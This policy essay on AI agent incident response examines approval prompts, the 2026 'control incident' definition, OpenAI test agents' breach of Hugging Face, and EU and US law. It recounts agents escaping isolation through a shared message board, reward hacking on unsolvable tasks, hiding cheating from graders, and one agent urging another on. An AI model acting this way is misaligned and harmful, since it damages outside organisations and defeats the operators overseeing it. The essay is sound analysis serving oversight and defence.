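An approval prompt is worthwhile when an action is rare, could do serious damage and depends on something a person can find out. The employee who phones the supplier learns something that neither the agent nor an automated reviewer knows. If the answer would always be no, as with the customer list, a hard limit is better because a tired person might approve the request. For frequent actions that the company can easily undo, a delay or a copy helps more than another request for approval. Claude Code's automatic mode already allows edits inside a project without approval because the user can review them through version control.

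The harness should fill in the amount, recipient and origin of the request in the approval prompt from its own records, so that the reviewer does not have to rely on the agent's summary. Asking reviewers to approve plans instead of single commands may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run commands. They may reject many plans for reasons of taste, but the higher rate suggests that they at least read them.

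Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective human oversight requires the ability to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. A junior employee who sees only the words "Approve refund?" and is reprimanded for delays has almost none of these.

Companies already require a second signature for large payments, so a rule on approving agents' actions could extend that practice. To keep approval from becoming a formality, the rule could require the operator to test its reviewers by occasionally inserting dangerous requests and recording how many they catch. An assessor could then compare the catch rate with the number of requests each reviewer handles. The inserted requests must do nothing if approved, as in Anthropic's experiment.

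## Incidents caused by the agent itself

An approval prompt can't stop an agent that finds a way around it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. In the best publicly documented case, at OpenAI, no attacker was involved and nobody had told the agents to leave the test.

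### Control incidents and near-misses

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, either to define the task or to keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The limits may be implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation.

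A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. If the inbox agent tries to open the payroll manager's mail and the mail system blocks the attempt, that is probably a near-miss.

The agencies quote NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident from its incident response guide, SP 800-61r3. It covers events that, without lawful authority, endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It also covers violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. In a control incident, the AI system is the source, not the target, but one event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident.

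Suppose an agent needs a file and, without being told to, breaks into another firm's systems to get it. This is a control incident for the operator and a cybersecurity incident for the other firm. The other firm can see which systems the intruder reached but not who operates it. The operator can look up what the agent did and switch it off, but only if the operator knows something has happened.

Suppose the inbox agent pays a £200 refund although its instructions set a limit of £50. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among the control incidents that may lie outside the cyber domain. The payment endangers no information system, so it is a cybersecurity incident only if the company's security policy includes the refund limit. Under the new definition, it is a control incident wherever the limit is written. A £30 refund to the customer who falsely reported a lost parcel would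 probably be neither a cybersecurity incident nor a control incident, because the agent stayed within its limits.

The third case is an agent that forwards customers' orders because of hidden text in an email. The agencies treat this action as instructed by the attacker, so they don't count prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. That makes sense when investigators classify the event afterwards. But until somebody finds the hidden text, an agent sending customer data to an unknown address looks the same whether an attacker instructed it or it acted on its own. A response plan should therefore start the same way in both cases, by stopping the agent, preserving the records and then looking for an outsider's instructions.

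The idea of an AI incident without an attacker predates the term for it. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), workshop slides from a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, draws on a 2021 paper that distinguished intentional incidents, such as backdoors, from unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions. Official definitions still focused on harm to the AI system. A 2024 CISA exercise, described by SecurityWeek, covered incidents that endanger an AI system, other systems it enables or creates, or the information on them. That definition would arguably not have covered an agent breaking into a stranger's server without harming its own systems.

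The NSA's announcement of the October practices describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). An agent that defeated its operator's controls but affected no one else would meet the formal definition but might not fit this description. The formal definition would suit a reporting scheme better, because events without an outside victim can be warnings of worse ones.

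### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report that August. The agents ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

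The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Instead, they used an internal software service as a message board, got onto the internet through previously unknown flaws in that service, and searched for answers to their tasks. They found access keys that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one small part of the system to administrator-level access in several parts in less than 13 hours.

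The agents also took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and stored material in somebody's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. Modal says its own platform was not compromised, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour largely to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

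(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one of the 700 that some model had solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that many agents already had the right answer. They wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it, so they continued the break-in for no gain in score.

Some agents recognised that they had gone beyond the task and withdrew. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Its action was still uninstructed under the agencies' October definition if the agent that posted "GO" counts as neither the operator nor an adversary. If an outsider had hijacked that agent, the same action might count as instructed. The definition doesn't explicitly cover cases where one agent prompts another to act.

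### How the companies found out

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the weekend-long attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by the time it published a disclosure on 16 July. It knew the attacker was an autonomous AI agent but not who was responsible.

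On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI began an investigation after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and informed Hugging Face, which recognised two that it had already replaced. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

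Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent tried and failed to get around a block on internet access on 8 May, which was a near-miss by the October definitions. Other agents had succeeded by 26 May, which was probably a control incident, and an internal team noticed around that time.

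On 27 June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the software service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not been aware of the message board or understood its significance.

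### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym from running. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, and it locked the model's files away. It has since moved risky code into more strongly isolated environments with two independent layers of network controls. The agents' tests can no longer access the software service they had used.

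The largest change is in monitoring. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI uses other models to examine that text along with the agents' actions. It had monitored many training runs this way but not the July tests. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it improved them using lessons from this incident, so they might do less well against a different kind of misbehaviour.

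OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, so an agent could continue for about an hour after detection. If the 17,000 events at Hugging Face were spread evenly over two days, about 350 would occur in that hour. OpenAI's long-term goal is therefore to shut down severe cases automatically.

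OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, and training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. In a new test, OpenAI's standard instructions and product harness reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That is a large improvement for such a simple measure, but another incident could still occur over enough test runs.

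### An ordinary failure of isolation

One explanation is that OpenAI failed to isolate a dangerous test. Johnson reports that, according to cybersecurity experts, the companies' test environments that summer lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring. An agent on a computer with no route to the internet cannot attack Hugging Face, whatever it is trying to do, and security researchers have long studied computer viruses on isolated machines. OpenAI's report partly supports this view, conceding that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and calling least privilege, isolation and strong authentication as vital as ever.

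NIST, NSA and CISA agree that traditional security matters, but they say the incidents also raise "novel considerations" because of the agents' autonomy and hacking ability. One way to judge the disagreement is to compare each weakness with the existing practice that should have dealt with it:

| Weakness | Existing practice | Would it have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate tests shared a login to the software service | A separate login for each agent | Partly, because the second message board did not depend on the shared login |
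| The service had flaws that nobody knew about | Prompt updates | No, because there was no update to install |
| The service provided a route from the tests to the internet | Network isolation | Yes, if it had closed every indirect route |
| Early warnings did not end the tests | Escalation rules in a response plan | Probably, if staff had recognised the activity as an incident |
| Hugging Face users had exposed their access keys online | Replacing exposed keys | Partly, because the agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems |
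| Agents kept working on tasks that may be impossible | None | No |

The engineers are mostly right about prevention. Complete isolation would have protected Hugging Face, though it would not have stopped the agents from cheating. It would also have made some tests harder to run, because agents need outside software packages. OpenAI had tested its barriers, but not against agents that could find new flaws in them. This is a reason to apply an old rule more strictly.

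The case for new rules is stronger for incident response. An alert about a program scanning the network is suspicious in most systems, but in a hacking test it may mean that the test is working, so responders have to know what the task allowed. The July rebuild also cleared the message board without changing the model, which OpenAI had trained while its agents had access to an earlier board. The agents soon created another one. Responders ordinarily remove malicious software and restore the system the company wants to keep, but here the company wanted to keep the model that caused the trouble.

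Ordinary security advice also does not cover impossible tasks. An agent needs an acceptable way to give up on them, which conventional software such as a backup program has never needed.

### The ten voluntary practices

SP 800-61r3, revised in 2025, organises incident response around the functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. NIST, NSA and CISA build on both documents with ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

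**Prepare.** The first practice, designing and implementing technical controls, contains ten measures. Nine cite an existing outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework or the incident response guide. The tenth is to give agents clear instructions about the task's scope and limits, which conventional software does not need.

A citation shows only that a measure fits under an existing heading, and some of the nine go well beyond usual practice under that heading. For example, the agencies want organisations to find and restrict channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or run a model without monitoring. They recommend discarding each computing environment after one use and limiting communication between agents to the intended channels. Both measures would have made OpenAI's message board harder to create. The agencies also want network traffic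 to go only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway.

They also advise organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes. Both people and AI systems should test the controls, but AI systems should do so only where they could not harm critical systems if they strayed beyond the test.

The second practice is to prepare the organisation and its staff. Incident plans already contain severity levels and drills. The agencies extend these to cover control incidents and near-misses, and recommend a channel for outsiders to report an agent that is causing them trouble.

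They also recommend independent auditors. Critics cited by Johnson say that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a small group of organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. OpenAI did use one, CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood wrote a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the missed warnings of May and June, and letting OpenAI choose the dates made the auditors' independence less valuable.

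The third practice is to monitor for and detect unexpected activity, which is standard in incident response. Detection is harder with agents because their normal behaviour varies so much. A monitor needs information about the agent's task to distinguish a permitted action from one that breaches the agent's limits.

The fourth practice, validating and securing the monitors, matters more when the monitored agent might try to deceive them. OpenAI found that some agents had tried to erase or alter their outputs to hide cheating from automatic graders, although none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors use. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may share its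 blind spots, so conventional alarms on networks and accounts remain useful. One of these alarms finally exposed the activity at OpenAI.

**Respond.** The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. With agents, the evidence includes the model's written reasoning as well as the usual logs. OpenAI learned from this reasoning why agents had continued the break-in after finding the right answers. Investigators still need to check the reasoning against the record of what the agents did.

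The sixth practice is to mitigate and shut down undesired activity. The existing guide also covers containing incidents, but stopping an agent may leave its work in place. OpenAI's responders had to disable 311 repositories agents had used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts agents had created. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had regained administrator access with material earlier agents had left behind. If the company switched off the inbox agent, it would need to look for messages the agent had scheduled and tasks it had passed to other agents.

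**Recover.** The seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. Conventional recovery often means restoring a system to its earlier state, but that would also restore whatever weakness the agent had found. According to Johnson, the agencies want senior executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them about the risks. This might have helped in July, but only if someone had explained the message board to the executives. Testing resumed that month two days after responders discovered that agents had taken control of the software service.

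The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Incident response plans already cover notifying customers and authorities. An agent's operator may also have to contact an organisation it has no relationship with and admit that its own system was the attacker.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes reporting, which is formal notification to an authority, from information sharing, which is continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Reporting might let a government agency notice similar incidents at several companies, and sharing could let another developer use the details to check its own tests. Details can also help attackers once published, so companies need to have flaws fixed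 before publishing the details. OpenAI reported one flaw to the maker of the software service on 6 July, the day after it discovered the compromise.

Voluntary reporting is weakest for near-misses, because outsiders rarely learn about the ones a company doesn't disclose. Johnson writes that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Nobody can narrow that range without better monitoring and more consistent reports, which is one argument for making some reports mandatory.

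Most of this would be excessive for the company with the inbox agent. It mainly needs a way to shut off the agent and revoke its credentials, a log that the agent cannot edit, a monitored address for complaints, and a contact at the developer. It could add these to its existing incident plan in an afternoon, though it should also test that the shutoff works.

### Gaps in the incident response guide

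NIST was already looking at these questions before the Hugging Face breach. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) told a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 that the federal government's 2025 AI Action Plan had called for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine. At the same workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services was due to argue that traditional incident response frameworks are proven but that each phase needs rethinking for models and agents. His abstract (NIST, 2026) uses the four-phase cycle from an older version of the guide and covers attacks on AI systems, but not attacks by agents.

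NIST published its findings from the workshop as Internal Report 8621. It lists areas for future work, including updating its incident response guidelines and developing new resources for companies that build models. NIST also wants work on monitoring, evidence, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

Unclear responsibilities would cause trouble even in a small incident. If the inbox agent starts emailing strangers, the company can stop it and has the harness log. Only the developer can change the model, and it may be the only one who knows that other customers have reported the same behaviour. Each needs information from the other, and someone has to decide who warns the recipients. *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, has sections on the separate responsibilities of providers and consumers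 and on alignment with SP 800-61r3.

The NIST report records what participants at a meeting thought was missing, so it doesn't show how much damage the gaps have caused. But the meeting took place two months before the breach, when nobody had a reason to excuse or exaggerate that failure. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, which suggests that it sees the existing guide as the right place for at least part of the solution.

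### Victims of other organisations' agents

The October practices are written for the organisations that run agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly justified, but victims do have some guidance. Hugging Face, for example, could respond much as it would to a human intruder, and it contained the attack before it knew who was behind it.

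But a victim cannot find out alone whether the agent is still running, what it was looking for, or where it has put copies of the data. OpenAI's agents had placed some of Hugging Face's private data in public datasets. The operator can often answer these questions from its own logs, so requiring it to preserve those logs and share the relevant parts would help victims. Because the practices are voluntary, a victim cannot insist on this, or on being repaid for what it spent on the investigation.

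A channel for outside reports works only if the victim knows which operator to contact. Hugging Face found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers during its investigation, but the two companies connected their cases only on 20 July, after OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. A government agency or industry body could send details of an unexplained attack to all the major developers, which could then search their network gateway records. Developers would need to keep comparable records and trust that organization with information about their systems.

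Smaller victims would need more help than Hugging Face did. A company with a shared inbox and an order database probably has nobody who could reconstruct 17,000 events, and it might not notice the intrusion. The operator would have to find out what had happened and tell the company. On 13 July, OpenAI could not have warned anyone, because it did not yet know that its agents had broken in.

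## Existing law and agent-specific proposals

The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary. European authorities, however, can enforce three laws that already apply to many agents, though none was written with agents in mind. The NIS2 Directive binds organisations in important sectors, the Cyber Resilience Act binds makers of digital products, and the AI Act mostly binds companies that develop AI models and systems.

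### Cyber hygiene as a legal duty

NIS2 is the EU's 2022 directive on the security of networks and information systems. It covers 11 sectors that the Council of the EU lists as highly critical, including energy, transport and banking, as well as other sectors such as food and postal services. It mostly exempts small firms, those with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Each member state must write the directive into its own law, so the details vary.

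Article 21 requires organisations to manage their security risks and lists ten areas that their measures must include, among them incident handling, backups, supply-chain security and access control. Another is "basic cyber hygiene practices and cybersecurity training", so cyber hygiene is a legal duty in these sectors. The directive's preamble includes zero trust, software updates, network segmentation and identity management among its examples of cyber hygiene.

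Suppose a hospital runs an agent that reads patients' emails and books appointments. The duty on access control covers the agent's permissions, and the duty on supply chains covers the outside tools it uses. Article 21 also requires organisations to consider the state of the art, relevant standards and cost, so a regulator could treat official advice, such as the six agencies' guidance of May 2026, as evidence of what a careful operator now does. The hospital's duties would then expand without a new law, but it can't be sure beforehand what its regulator will expect.

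Organisations must also send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. These rules work well if someone steals patient records through the agent. It is less clear whether the hospital would have to report a break-in by its agent at another organisation, because the duty concerns incidents with a significant impact on the hospital's own services. Reporting near-misses is voluntary.

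As of 1 July 2026, a separate proposal to amend NIS2 still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Meanwhile, EU officials are asking for better compliance with existing rules. In a July plan on advanced AI and cybersecurity, the European Commission (2026) urged organisations to strengthen their cyber hygiene and risk management and to start using AI to fix vulnerabilities faster.

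### Duties on makers of digital products

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies supply in the EU, including remote services a product needs to work. Under the Act's timetable, makers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The Act's main duties begin on 11 December 2027. A European Commission press release (2026) describes these duties as security by design. They include secure default settings, security updates, protection against unauthorised access and a software bill of materials.

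Some of the duties suit agents well. A maker must protect stored data, commands and settings against changes the user has not authorised, and a regulator could apply this to an agent's poisoned memory. Products must also record security-related activity, although users may switch this off.

The requirement that makers supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities is much harder to apply. Everyone who makes an agent that reads outside text knows about prompt injection, but nobody knows how to eliminate it. If prompt injection counts as a vulnerability in the product, a literal reading would keep most such agents off the European market from December 2027. The requirement applies on the basis of a risk assessment and only "where applicable", so regulators could choose a milder reading. They might accept an agent whose maker has limited what a successful injection can do. A technical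 standard could settle this without any change to the Act.

The Act does not cover purely online services that aren't part of a product, which may exclude an inbox agent that the company uses through a website. It also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. That exemption probably covers many of the free skills on ClawHub, even though a free skill can do as much damage as a paid one.

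### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). General-purpose models can perform many kinds of task, and the most capable carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of these most capable models have extra duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must test their models against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

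The cybersecurity duty protects the model from outsiders, while the duty to assess and reduce risks covers harm the model could do to them. The second duty expressly includes risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. Both duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed AI agents among the uses of general-purpose models, and AI acting outside human control among the risks that providers must address.

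Stricter rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess credit. Their providers will have to build in automatic logs, human oversight and resistance to attacks, including inputs designed to make the system err. An agent that scores CVs would normally be high-risk, but the inbox agent would not, because the list of high-risk uses doesn't include answering customers or issuing refunds.

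These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time, which had made compliance more expensive than expected.

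artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* contains the rules on reporting incidents with high-risk systems. Providers have at most 15 days after they or the operator become aware of a serious incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An incomplete first report is acceptable. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

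Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026. However, the amendment also postponed the section that determines which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The official guidance was due in August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September of that year, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

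The Act's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that steals another company's private code might cause none of these. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models fits such cases better because it sets a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

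The amendment also changed who supervises agents. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office is now solely responsible for AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. Providers of such high-risk systems report serious incidents directly to the Office, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains. The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI if it sells an agent that runs on an OpenAI model, but national authorities supervise a small software firm that builds the inbox agent on the same model. Two very similar agents can thus have different regulators, and investigators may need records from both the model's developer and the firm that built the agent.

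The Act does impose one new requirement on the inbox agent. Since August 2026, interactive AI systems have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Ms Jones must therefore be able to find out that AI wrote the reply about her parcel. The Act doesn't require the company to cap the agent's refunds.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's escapes from test environments were the first real test of these powers. At the end of July, European Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

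Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said without naming any company that the Office's requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

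Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. It can also punish a company for obstructing an inquiry. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own".

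The main obstacle to applying the EU AI Act is its exemption for research. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, Article 2(8) excludes research and development on models before they reach the market, and Article 3(63) leaves such models out of the definition of a general-purpose model. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because both occurred during testing and OpenAI's agents ran mostly on a research model that the company did not intend to release.

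People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The wording of Article 55 supports this argument, because a duty to assess risks from a model's "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But the duty applies only to providers of general-purpose models, and a model that is never put on the market does not legally count as one. The Commission's case would be stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents, if OpenAI had put that model on the European market by July.

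Article 2(8) also says that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses this phrase for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly, even though the agents did affect the real world. The agents also broke into Hugging Face about three weeks before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, so the companies may argue that the Commission cannot fine them for what happened before then.

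If the companies win, a developer will have fewer duties under the AI Act when it tests a dangerous model with its safeguards switched off than when it sells a safer version to the public. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption as a way to support innovation and respect freedom of science. An agent that can get onto the internet on its own can harm outsiders before anyone releases it, whereas a prototype that stays in a laboratory puts few of them at risk. A small change to the exemption's wording, to exclude tests that could affect other people's systems, would have a large effect.

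### The United States

American policy relies more on voluntary standards. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides it into three parts: industry-led standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research on agent security and identity. NIST requested public comments on security threats by 9 March. It also issued the concept paper on agent identity and, with the NSA and CISA, the October practices on incidents. According to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), the initiative will explore extending existing cybersecurity frameworks to agents and examine whether new models are necessary.

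Two other NIST projects start from the existing frameworks. One is the Cyber AI Profile. In its preliminary draft, open for comment until 30 January 2026, Megas and colleagues asked reviewers whether there were significant gaps between current practices and what AI requires.

NIST also plans a series of "control overlays". Its main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, contains more than a thousand detailed measures, and an overlay selects the ones that matter for one kind of system and adapts them to it. NIST has proposed separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. These could have more force than the profile because federal agencies already have to apply controls from SP 800-53. A private company could still ignore the overlays unless a customer wrote them into a contract.

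Some American states have passed binding rules on AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, that counts as a critical incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Like the AI Act's definition, California's could leave out a break-in that costs another company a great deal of money but injures nobody.

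### Proposals written for agents

Several organisations have written recommendations specifically for agents. OWASP's 2026 list for agentic applications names ten risks: hijacking of an agent's goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, compromised components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust, and rogue agents. The list is useful for checking whether a company has overlooked a risk, but it doesn't define what a company must do to pass an assessment, so a law could not simply require compliance with it.

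Singapore's government published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It asks organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. It gives more attention than most security guidance to the people who use an agent, who need to know what it can do and when to take over.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) came out of a meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents' risks. Developers should design agents with least privilege, traceable identity and auditability. Before and during deployment, organisations should validate an agent, make it resilient to attack and check that it remains stable alongside other agents. Once it is running, they should continuously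 check that it works properly, be able to interrupt it, and ensure that people can understand its behaviour and oversee it.

Bengio and colleagues admit that the principles differ in maturity. Some already have compatible tools, while work on groups of agents and on agents' supply chains is still at the research stage. They describe the main report as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". Endorsement by so many experts therefore doesn't mean that all ten principles are ready to become law.

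*Agentic AI in Practice*, by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, recommends building in governance and security from the start, making agents auditable, requiring human intervention in critical functions, creating global standards, monitoring risks in real time and training users. Its example is a cybersecurity training platform with a digital double of a chief executive, called Superhero Ali. The platform has role-based access and checks its sources, but the example includes no data on whether these measures prevented harm. A training assistant is also a much weaker test of the recommendations than an agent that can move money would be.

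The table compares the main duties in the three European laws with the two sets of voluntary proposals:

| | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act (high-risk systems) | Bengio and colleagues | Cybersecurity Tech Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | No specific duty | Protection against unauthorised changes to data and commands | Resistance to inputs designed to cause errors | Resilience to attack | Input validation |
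| Identity and permissions | Access control | Protection against unauthorised access | Protection against outsiders altering the system | Least privilege, traceable identity | Role-based access, distinguishable agent identities |
| Components | Supply-chain security | Checks on components, bill of materials | Written agreements with suppliers | No separate principle | No specific measure |
| Records | No explicit duty to keep logs | Record of security-related activity | Automatic logs | Auditability | Auditable systems |
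| Human approval | None | None | Human oversight, with a way to stop the system | Human oversight, interruptibility | Human intervention above set thresholds |
| Incidents | First warning within 24 hours | First warning within 24 hours | Report within 15 days, sooner in the gravest cases | Monitoring and interruption | Monitoring and alerts |
| Who is covered | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Mainly makers | Mainly providers | Everyone who builds or runs agents | Developers and institutions |
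| Binding? | Yes, through national law | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No |

Human approval is essential in the voluntary proposals, but the two cybersecurity laws do not address it. The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk uses. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is therefore unlikely to need human approval under any of the three laws, however large the payment. The laws are stricter about incidents, setting deadlines for reporting them to the authorities, while the voluntary proposals focus on detecting and stopping them.

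### Voluntary guidelines or binding duties

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, argues for voluntary rules in *The Rise of AI Agents*. It proposes that NIST and other agencies write separate guidelines for each sector instead of a "one-size-fits-all mandate". The guidelines would help organisations decide when an agent may act alone, when a person must oversee it and who is responsible if it fails. The government would also pay for research and help companies share anonymised incident reports.

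The EU's experience supports part of this argument. Its legislators set the duties for high-risk systems before the technical standards existed, then had to postpone many of those duties by 16 months. The delay favored companies that had waited over those that had already spent money preparing for the original date. Sector-specific rules also make sense, because a mistaken refund and a mistaken prescription need very different safeguards.

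However, the R Street Institute concedes that risks such as memory poisoning and unexpected behaviour among several agents can span companies' systems and "lack clearly defined ownership or liability". It concludes that the government should fund research on these risks. Research would help, but it wouldn't give any particular company a reason to pay for the safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues come closer to arguing for binding duties. They judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. The National Law Review cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 14.4% of organisations said their agents went live with full security approval. Gravitee sells products for managing agents, so it benefits from reporting a low figure. Still, if the figure is roughly right,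 many organisations neglect controls they already know about.

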